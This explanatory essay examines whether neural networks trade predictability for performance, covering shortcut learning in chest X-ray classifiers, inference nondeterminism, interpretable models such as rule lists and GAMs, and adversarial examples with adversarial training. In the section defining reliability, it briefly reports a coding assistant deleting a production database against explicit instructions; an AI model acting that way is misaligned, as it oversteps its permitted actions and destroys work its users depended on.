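# Performance and predictability in neural networks, and what reliability requires

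## What do performance and predictability mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers fitted to examples, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Networks read medical scans, translate, play board games and write code, and on many such tasks they beat every model that a person could read through and check. But it is hard to predict what a network will do, to explain its answer afterwards, or to prove that it will never make a certain mistake. Networks may perform well because they use patterns that people cannot easily follow, which would also make them hard to predict. If so, anyone who has to show that a system is reliable, in a hospital or an aircraft for instance, may have to give up some performance.

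In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

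The 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data. The AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also revealed the hospital. Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether such networks generalize to new hospitals. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that networks that match radiologists on X-rays from familiar hospitals still often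 do worse elsewhere.

### How training selects features

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function f_θ(x), which turns an input x into a prediction using parameters θ fixed by earlier data. A neural network is a very flexible function of this kind, made up of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (for the first layer, the brightness of each pixel), computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The weights are the parameters, and the pneumonia network had 6,963,081 of them.

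Training starts from weights that do the task badly and improves them in small steps. A loss function L measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. Its gradient ∇L gives, for every weight, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the training program moves the weights the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The number η is the step size, which Zech and colleagues set at 0.01 to begin with. This is gradient descent.

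A feature is a property of the input that a network computes and uses. The last layer shows most plainly how training selects features. Suppose that layer multiplies features h₁, h₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, … and converts the sum into a probability p of pneumonia. Let y be 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. For the usual loss, the gradient for w_j on one X-ray is (p − y)h_j, the error times the feature. Averaged over the training data, this measures how closely the feature is associated with the remaining errors. If h_j tends to be high where the network's estimate is too low, training increases w_j. The chain rule of calculus carries the same correction back to the earlier layers, which compute the features. The gradient doesn't depend on whether a feature has anything to do with lungs, so between a cloudy patch and a metal token, the one that lowers the loss more gets the larger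 weight.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes shortcut learning as reliance on a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no causal link to the task. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) stresses that a network may carry information about the hospital without relying on it, so the presence of that information doesn't establish shortcut learning. Zech and colleagues manipulated the cue and found evidence that a network relied more on the hospital when it was a better predictor of pneumonia. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varied the pneumonia rate at each while keeping the overall rate the same. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the trained network scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 on patients in Indiana. When both rates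 were 5%, it scored 0.739 and 0.732.

The same study also contains a written rule. Too few radiology reports mentioned hernias to train a model on, so the researchers marked a patient as having a hernia whenever the word "hernia" appeared in the report. Anyone can read this rule, see that it will go wrong on a report that says "no hernia", and fix it. The pneumonia network has no such rule to read. Whatever it has learned about lungs or tokens is spread over millions of unnamed weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what changing one would do.

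### Performance, reliability and four kinds of predictability

*Performance* is how well a model does its task on average, which the AUC of 0.931 measures. *Interpretability*, for Gambhir and colleagues, is the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. A shallow decision tree is highly interpretable. *Reliability* is the degree to which a system does what people require of it, over time and under stated conditions, with failures that are rare and bounded. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that reliability is independent of raw capability. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which was capable enough in ordinary use but deleted a production database against explicit instructions.

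*Predictability* is how well people can know a system's behaviour in advance, and the word covers at least four things.

*Consistency* means that the same task, run again under the same conditions, gives the same result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 test in which an open language model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so chance should have played no part, yet it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The answers varied because the server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch changes the order in which it adds numbers. Because of rounding,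 a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the word the model chooses. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of processors can also change answers.

*Robustness* means that small or irrelevant changes to the input do not change the result. In a puzzle that circulated in early 2026, somebody wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and must decide whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car must be there. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 100 of 100 runs when its only instruction was to reason in four set steps. With the same instruction inside two longer prompts, like those used in products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one and 6 of 20 with the other. This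 is one question and a small number of runs, so it illustrates robustness but is weak evidence about language models in general. Adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to make a network err, are a harsher test.

*Foreseeable failure* means that one can tell beforehand which cases a system will get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues reserve the word "predictability" for this sense. The usual instrument is stated confidence: if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones, a hospital can send the doubtful X-rays to a radiologist. Networks often lack this property where it would help most. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, notes that the standard confidence score tends to become more overconfident the further an input lies from the training data. For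 medical images, no confidence score beats simple baselines consistently across tasks and changes of setting, according to *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*

*Forecastable ability* means that one can say before training what a network will be able to do. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a forecast that failed. The researchers expected X-rays from a single region to contain fewer misleading cues, so that a detector trained on them would also work in other regions. The detector did well on images from that region and badly on images from elsewhere.

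### How the senses come apart

A system can be predictable in one respect and quite unpredictable in another. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of Garry Kasparov playing chess. A much weaker onlooker cannot foresee his moves but can predict with some confidence that he will win. The argument applies equally to a program such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to the University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics*. The onlooker has to know what the player is trying to achieve and that the player is good enough to achieve it. In chess, the rules define the aim. People thought they knew what the pneumonia network had been trained to do, but they were slightly wrong. Training had fitted it to rank X-rays from two particular hospitals, a task that overlaps with finding pneumonia but differs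 from it.

A model can also be consistent while performing badly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car wash question to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times with no further instructions, and it answered wrongly every time. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so 20 failures out of 20 receive the maximum score of 1. When Jo told the model to reason in the four steps, it succeeded in 85% of runs, which made it far more useful but lowered its consistency score to 0.49. Consistent failure does have an advantage, since a user who has seen it once knows to expect it again. But the model was confident each time, so its answers would not have warned a user who did not already know the right one.

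### Averages, worst cases and the Pareto frontier

An average-case measure is the expected error over inputs drawn from some distribution, E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where ℓ is the loss on a single case. Accuracy, AUC and success rate are all averages. A worst-case measure is the largest error over a set S of inputs, max ℓ(f(x), y) for x in S. The set S has to be stated, because almost any classifier gets some garbled input wrong.

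The forecast that the stronger player will win is about the average case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games by causing blunders that ordinary opponents never provoke.

Performance can also be measured on groups of cases, which fall between the average and the single worst input. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a classifier that was right for 89% of men with a high body-mass index but detected only about 10% (±10 points) of those who had the condition. When few people have a condition, a model can be accurate by nearly always answering "no". Averages also don't show which patients a model fails. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares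 two simpler kinds of model on more than 250,000 critical-care admissions. Models that perform alike across a whole hospital can still disagree about individual patients. Here the disagreement showed up repeatedly among heart patients, although smaller subgroups had too few cases to judge. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would still have a good average.

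When two goods compete, the Pareto frontier is the set of options for which one good can rise only if the other falls. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the server's arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the ordinary server took 26 seconds for a batch of work, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved one took 42. The 55-second version is not on the frontier, because the 42-second one is faster and just as repeatable. The other two are on it, and choosing between them means choosing between speed and repeatability. Soon afterwards, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the 42-second version, so the frontier had moved. Measurements show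 only the best systems built so far, so a trade-off between them may be unavoidable, or it may exist only because nobody has built a better system yet.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that performance and predictability conflict can therefore mean three things.

On the first version, performance depends on features that are too faint or too numerous for people to name and follow, so removing them by any method lowers accuracy. If this is right, networks must trade some performance for predictability, and no new method will change that. Scorzato defends a related view, that the complexity of deep networks hinders any estimate of their reliability, because such an estimate requires some interpretability and cannot rest on statistics alone.

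On the second version, predictability reduces performance, but better methods can shrink the loss. Gambhir and colleagues lean this way on interpretability. They accept that it trades off against expressivity, the range of functions that a model can represent, but they treat it as a deliberate design choice rather than an inherent property. Repeatable answers fit this version well because producing them now slows models down less than it used to, though a loss of accuracy may not shrink in the same way.

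On the third version, the conflict is an artefact of poor modelling or measurement. Either some of the apparent performance was not real, or better data would have given both performance and predictability. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* describes a 2026 preprint in which models did well on medical image benchmarks without receiving the images, so a high score there is poor evidence of skill at reading scans. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues found that networks that infer a tumour's molecular markers from pictures of tissue pick up signals from other, correlated traits of the tumour. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* reports that the networks were right just over 80% of the time on some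 of these tasks, while predictions based only on the tumour's grade, which pathologists already record, were right about 75% of the time.

The pneumonia network shows how hard it can be to tell the versions apart. When both hospitals had the same rate of disease, the gap between familiar and new patients almost disappeared, which supports the third version. (The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a moderate gap could have gone undetected.) A defender of the first version can reply that the hospital's traces did raise the score on patients from those two hospitals, and that no radiologist would have thought of using them. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ over whether the task was to rank the patients of two hospitals or to recognise pneumonia, and we cannot decide that from the AUC alone.

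## Are models that people can read less accurate?

The usual answer is yes. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) described two ways of learning from data. Most statisticians (98%, by Breiman's estimate) assumed a fairly simple equation for how nature produces the data, fitted its parameters and drew conclusions from them. The rest treated nature's mechanism as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted new cases well. Breiman sided with the minority but thought that the most accurate predictors were generally complex and hard to interpret, a drawback he called the Occam dilemma.

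His main example compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a case to reach an answer. He graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. A random forest builds perhaps 100 trees, each with some randomness, and takes the answer that gets the most votes. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because following 100 trees at once is nearly impossible. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets he reported. For five of those data sets, the table gives the percentage of new cases that each method got wrong.

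| Data set | Inputs | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Glass | 9 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 16 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 256 pixels | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The difference is about 1 percentage point for diabetes and 11 for handwritten digits, so even in these results the accuracy lost by using a readable model depends heavily on the data. Charts of the supposed trade-off don't show this variation. They plot types of model by accuracy and interpretability, with the more accurate types shown as less interpretable. DARPA, the American military's research agency, included such a chart in its call for proposals on explainable AI, and *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) includes a recent one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects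 that DARPA's chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also doubts that anyone could fairly compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

### The argument from expressivity

There is also a mathematical reason to expect some loss. Let R(f) be the expected error of a model f on new cases. Let B be a large class of models, such as decision trees of any size, and let S be a readable class inside it, such as trees with at most ten end points. Every model in S is also in B, so

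min R(f) over B ≤ min R(f) over S

The best readable model can equal the best model overall, but it cannot beat it.

Sometimes it is strictly worse. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

People can read a GAM one curve at a time, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose performance on data dominated by interactions among many inputs. An interaction between just two inputs can also cause errors. Suppose that either of two drugs cures a disease on its own, but the two together cancel out. A GAM adds a separate score for each drug, so its scores for "no drugs" and "both drugs" have the same total as its scores for "first drug only" and "second drug only". It therefore cannot score both single-drug patients above both of the others, and any cut-off gets at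 least one of the four kinds of patient wrong. A decision tree with four end points gets all four right and is also easy to read, so one kind of readable model can succeed where another fails.

The inequality concerns the best model in each class, and training has only a limited sample from which to find it. For the model f̂ that training picks from S,

R(f̂) = min R(f) over S + estimation error

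Estimation error comes from fitting chance patterns in the sample. A larger class of models lowers approximation error but often raises estimation error, so a small class can be more accurate when data are scarce. Simple models don't always have this advantage. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) points to theoretical work suggesting that networks often avoid such overfitting even when they have more parameters than training examples. If data were unlimited, any loss in accuracy would fall on the less expressive class, but we have to measure whether there is a loss and how large it is.

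### Rudin's reply

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns are easy to understand, such as age or number of past offences. On such data, she argues, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the columns, turned into a probability) and short lists of rules often do about as well as deep networks once somebody has prepared the columns properly.

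Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules with true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else.

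CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard. Older methods added one condition at a time and might end up with 200 conditions when 5 would have been enough. CORELS uses theorems to discard most of the possible lists without checking them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

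This is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and according to Rudin its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company published it. Matching COMPAS shows that the courts gain little accuracy from a secret formula, but not that they would gain little from a complex one. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about as accurately as interpretable ones. A short model is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake about 73% of the time (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a form with three.

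Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where interpretability seems to have raised accuracy. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Interpreting the results let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit of interpretability because they hold the data fixed.

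### Rashomon sets

A short list of rules can match a complex model because many different models may predict almost equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same events. For a class of models F and a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model f in F with

R(f) ≤ min R + ε

where the minimum is over F. He gave the example of choosing 5 variables out of 30 for a linear equation. There are 142,506 ways to choose, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the best. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

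Uncertain outcomes help to make these sets large. Suppose a population consists of four equal groups whose risks of rearrest are 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%. The best yes-or-no prediction is "no" for the two lower groups and "yes" for the two higher ones, and it is wrong 30% of the time overall. A complicated model that knows all four risks can do no better, and a single rule that separates the lower groups from the higher ones does just as well. But the rule loses some information, so its AUC is 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the complicated model, counting ties as half. A readable model may therefore match an opaque one on accuracy but not on another measure.

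Breiman took the Rashomon effect as an objection to simple data models, because if many equations fit equally well, nobody can tell which one describes nature. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the same effect helps to resolve his dilemma between accuracy and simplicity, because if there are enough accurate models, some of them are probably simple.

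Suppose, for example, that doctors understand only 10 of the 30 variables, so they can read 252 of the 142,506 equations. Suppose also that 1% of all equations are nearly as good as the best, and that a readable equation is as likely to be good as any other. We should then expect two or three good readable equations, and the chance of at least one is about 92% (1 − 0.99²⁵²). If only 0.1% of equations are good, the chance drops to 22%. These figures treat the equations as independent, which they aren't quite, because they share variables. More importantly, the figures assume that being readable doesn't make an equation worse. That is plausible for a medical table, where somebody recorded each column because it seemed relevant, but much less plausible for an X-ray.

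### Comparisons on tabular data

The evidence from tabular data mostly favours Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older study by Hand, in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of data sets. In medicine, the remaining few per cent could matter a good deal. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested newer models, comparing seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They used 68,500 runs to search widely for good settings. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data, which still allows for small losses on particular data sets.

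In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods for regression (predicting a number) on 137 real tables and seven for classification (here, predicting yes or no) on another 79. All the methods count as interpretable, so the study shows how much accuracy varies among models that people can read, but not how they compare with opaque ones.

In regression, accuracy varied a lot among the readable models. The most accurate were explainable boosting machines, which are GAMs that build up their curves through many small corrections, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models were among the least accurate. Adding powers and products of the inputs made a linear model more accurate but gave people many more terms to follow, so something like Breiman's dilemma reappears among the readable models. In classification,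 the boosting machines were slightly more accurate than the rest and one simple method did badly, but the others had no consistent ranking.

Symbolic regression performed worse relative to the other methods as the tables gained more rows. Billa and colleagues attribute this to its strong preference for short formulas, which probably kept it from capturing finer patterns. The argument from expressivity leads us to expect this, because estimation error shrinks with more data and the limits of what the model class can express account for more of the remaining error.

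Readable models can also take much longer to train. One method, which searches for the best small decision tree instead of adding questions one at a time, took about 100 times as long as ordinary tree-building. Its trees were considerably smaller, but their accuracy was about the same or slightly lower. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a dilemma partly because the only simple models he considered were linear models and unoptimized trees. But if optimizing a tree makes it smaller and no more accurate, optimized trees would not have matched the accuracy of his forests. The newer GAMs seem more likely to have done so.

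According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, boosted decision trees, which are opaque models that add up many small trees, generally outperform deep networks on tables. When a network does learn something useful from a table, rules can sometimes express it. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained small networks on three medical data sets and then evolved sets of rules to imitate the networks' answers. The rules sometimes did better than the network they imitated, particularly for patients with extreme values.

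In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz define a trade-off as a hard choice between two goods that one cannot have together. By that definition, there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for many tabular datasets, although the analyst may need more time and computing power to get both.

### Images, sound and language

The columns of a good table are already features that people understand, but a model receives a photograph as a list of pixel brightnesses, a recording as a list of sound-pressure readings, and a text as a list of tokens. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes most of its brightness values but not what it shows. A short rule about the 118th pixel cannot recognise a tumour, because that pixel may show tissue in one scan and background in the next.

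People therefore have to design meaningful features, or a model has to learn them. People designed them by hand for decades, but Crook and colleagues point out that this never worked well enough in image recognition and language. Networks succeeded by learning their own features during training. Crook and colleagues think these features capture "hidden patterns", complex combinations of inputs that carry real information about the answer. Rudin had argued that if a pattern is important enough for an opaque model to use, an interpretable model might find it too. Crook and colleagues reply that after decades of poor results, simpler models probably cannot learn the patterns these tasks require.

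That inference rests on the failure so far to find a readable model that does as well, and somebody may yet find one. But researchers have had strong reasons to look, so for images and language Crook and colleagues have the stronger argument. They also make a modest claim, that for some real tasks better performance necessarily means less explainability. A single such task would make the claim true, so good results from readable models on tabular data cannot refute it.

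An example in Breiman's essay suggests that the extra accuracy comes from combining many weak clues. To recognize handwritten digits, Amit and Geman defined many thousands of small geometric features, although the usual advice had been to reduce the data to a few informative ones. They then averaged over 1,000 shallow trees, each built from random selections of those features. The error on new digits was 0.7%, close to the limit of human accuracy. Their system was not a neural network, and people could presumably have understood any one of its features, but nobody could follow how thousands of them combined into an answer.

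Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into a vision model without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, cites six papers in support. These designs make part of the model readable. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, predicts named concepts and bases its answer on them, but it still uses an ordinary network to get from the pixels to the concepts. So a claim that an interpretable vision model is just as accurate may be correct even though most of the computation remains opaque. Weight-sparse transformers, language models trained to keep most weights at zero, are an attempt to make the network itself easier to follow.

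### Does a readable form bring understanding?

In the late 1970s Breiman studied delays in criminal trials and showed a large decision tree to a group of judges in Colorado. One of the tree's questions was whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. As he was leaving, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had known all along that District N was dragging its feet. But the tree contained nothing about effort, and the district might have had harder cases or too few courtrooms. The judge had read the tree correctly and then added an explanation he already believed. Experts may be especially prone to this. Ramachandram and colleagues describe research in which laypeople trusted explanations that were faithful to the model, while experts trusted explanations that agreed with what they already thought.

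The Rashomon effect, in which different models are about equally accurate, makes the problem worse. To illustrate it, Breiman wrote three five-variable equations and asked the reader to suppose that their errors were within 1% of one another. Only one variable appears in more than one equation. Anyone can read all three, but each gives a different account of which variables matter, and their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Gambhir and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, which is the ability to connect a model's structure to what people know about the subject. They note that Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational constant.

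A model in a readable form may still be hard to understand. Billa and colleagues limited their ordinary decision trees to six levels of questions because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of branching and end points. Kodavanti and colleagues say that the most accurate sets of rules are often too complicated to follow. Researchers also disagree on how to measure interpretability. Billa and colleagues count terms and branches, and only within one family of models at a time. They also note that decision trees ranked low on the criteria used by Kruschel and colleagues, although most people would call a small tree one of the easiest models to read. The finding that models of tabular data can be accurate without being less interpretable therefore depends partly on whether a reader can take in a GAM with dozens of curves.

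A short model lets people know its behaviour in advance. Anyone who reads the three rules from Broward County can see that they will predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man, and can object before a court uses them. But the rules don't show which of those men will not be arrested, so even a judge who fully understands the model cannot tell when it is wrong.

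## Do networks rely on patterns that people cannot see?

Much of the evidence for the hidden patterns that Crook and colleagues describe comes from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network err. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a famous case in which a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after researchers changed the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Some attacks are visible but look harmless. Stickers on a stop sign made a network classify it as a yield sign, and a pair of patterned glasses made face-recognition software identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

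An image altered to fool one network often fools others too, and they may even give the same wrong answer. Researchers did not expect this at first. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks learn some features that help to predict the answer but that a tiny alteration can reverse. On this account, different networks learn similar features because those features are in the data, so the same alteration can fool them all.

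### Attacking a network and training against attacks

Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss to change the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient to change the pixels. To make a network f mistake an image x for class t, the usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from x′ = x and repeats the step

x′ ← Π(x′ − α∇L(f(x′), t))

Here α is the step size, the gradient is with respect to the pixels, and Π moves the image back within a distance ε of the original whenever a step takes it too far. Two common measures of that distance are ℓ₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ℓ∞, the largest change to any one value.

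Ilyas and colleagues mostly used an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If an attacker spread the permitted change evenly, each number would move by about 0.009, or roughly 2 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

Adversarial training is the main defence. It replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

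min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Δ is the set of permitted alterations. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. No program can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates the solution. For each batch of images, it holds the weights fixed and takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss (Ilyas and colleagues used seven). It then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. The next batch needs new alterations because the old ones may no longer fool the updated network.

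A network with ordinary training classified 95.25% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but 0.0% after an attack with the limit of 0.5. An adversarially trained network still classified 70.90% correctly under attack, but it was less accurate on ordinary pictures. Such figures hold only for the attacks people have tried, and a stronger attack can lower them.

### Useful features and robust features

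Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function h that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is *useful* if, for some ρ > 0,

E[y·h(x)] ≥ ρ

In words, the feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is *robustly useful* if, for some γ > 0,

E[ min over δ in Δ of y·h(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

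A useful feature is robust if it still points to the right answer on average after an attacker has altered every input in the most harmful permitted way. A useful, non-robust feature points to the right answer on average when the inputs are unaltered, but not after such an attack.

Suppose a program tells cats from dogs by two measurements. Ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Fur texture averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After rescaling, ear shape has a usefulness of 0.71 and texture 0.89, so texture distinguishes the animals better on ordinary pictures. If an attacker can shift either measurement by 0.2, the usefulness of ear shape drops to 0.57, but that of texture drops to −0.89, which means texture now indicates the wrong animal.

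Ordinary training does not discourage the program from using the texture. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a similar case where both classes follow bell curves. If the measurements vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its class average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for ear shape and 40 for texture. A typical cat then scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, where any positive score means "cat". Shifting the texture by 0.2 lowers the score by 8 to −3, so the program calls the cat a dog.

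For small attacks, they prove that adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if each variance σ² were larger, namely

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. With λ = 25, for example, the weight on ear shape hardly changes (0.93), while the weight on texture drops from 40 to about 1.9. A typical cat now scores 1.12, and the same attack only reduces this to 0.73.

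Whether a feature is robust depends on the alterations in Δ, and researchers usually choose ones that people would barely notice. This choice connects non-robust features with patterns people cannot see, because the definitions don't refer to people.

### A training set with fewer fragile features

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data to see whether ordinary training would then produce a robust network. Nobody can list these features, so the researchers used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. Let g(x) be the numbers that this network computes for a picture x in its second-to-last layer, which the last layer uses to pick a class. For each training picture x with label y, they took another training picture at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until its g nearly matched g(x). They labeled the result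 y, then trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures in the ordinary way.

The starting picture is chosen at random, so it has nothing to do with y. Any feature that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as it was in that picture, so a new network gains nothing by using it. A control experiment used an ordinarily trained network as the filter instead. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures that each network classified correctly.

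| Training method | Training pictures | No attack | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | Original | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary | Robustified | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary | Control | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training produced some robustness when the pictures had gone through the robust filter and almost none when they hadn't, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. But the network trained on filtered pictures was much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

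The gap is wider under stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The adversarially trained network got 61.6% right and the network trained on robustified pictures got 2.0%. They found that the second network was still using non-robust features, so the filter had not removed them. Their explanation is that a robust feature can be made up of smaller non-robust ones, which a new network can learn instead. The experiment still supports a link between fragile features and fragile networks, but it doesn't completely separate the two kinds of feature.

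### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class. In one version the target is random. In the other it follows a fixed permutation of the classes, so that the target for every deer is "dog" and the target for every bird is "cat".
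3. Alter the picture within the limit of 0.5 until the network assigns it to the target class, and relabel it with that class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and test it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabelled. The picture of a deer still looks like a deer, but its label is "dog". Yet the network trained on it learned to classify ordinary pictures. It got 63.3% right after training with random targets and 43.7% with permuted ones, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

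On restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, against 96.6%. (These are harder to judge. Of the 203 original categories in that set, 118 are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" might score about 58%.)

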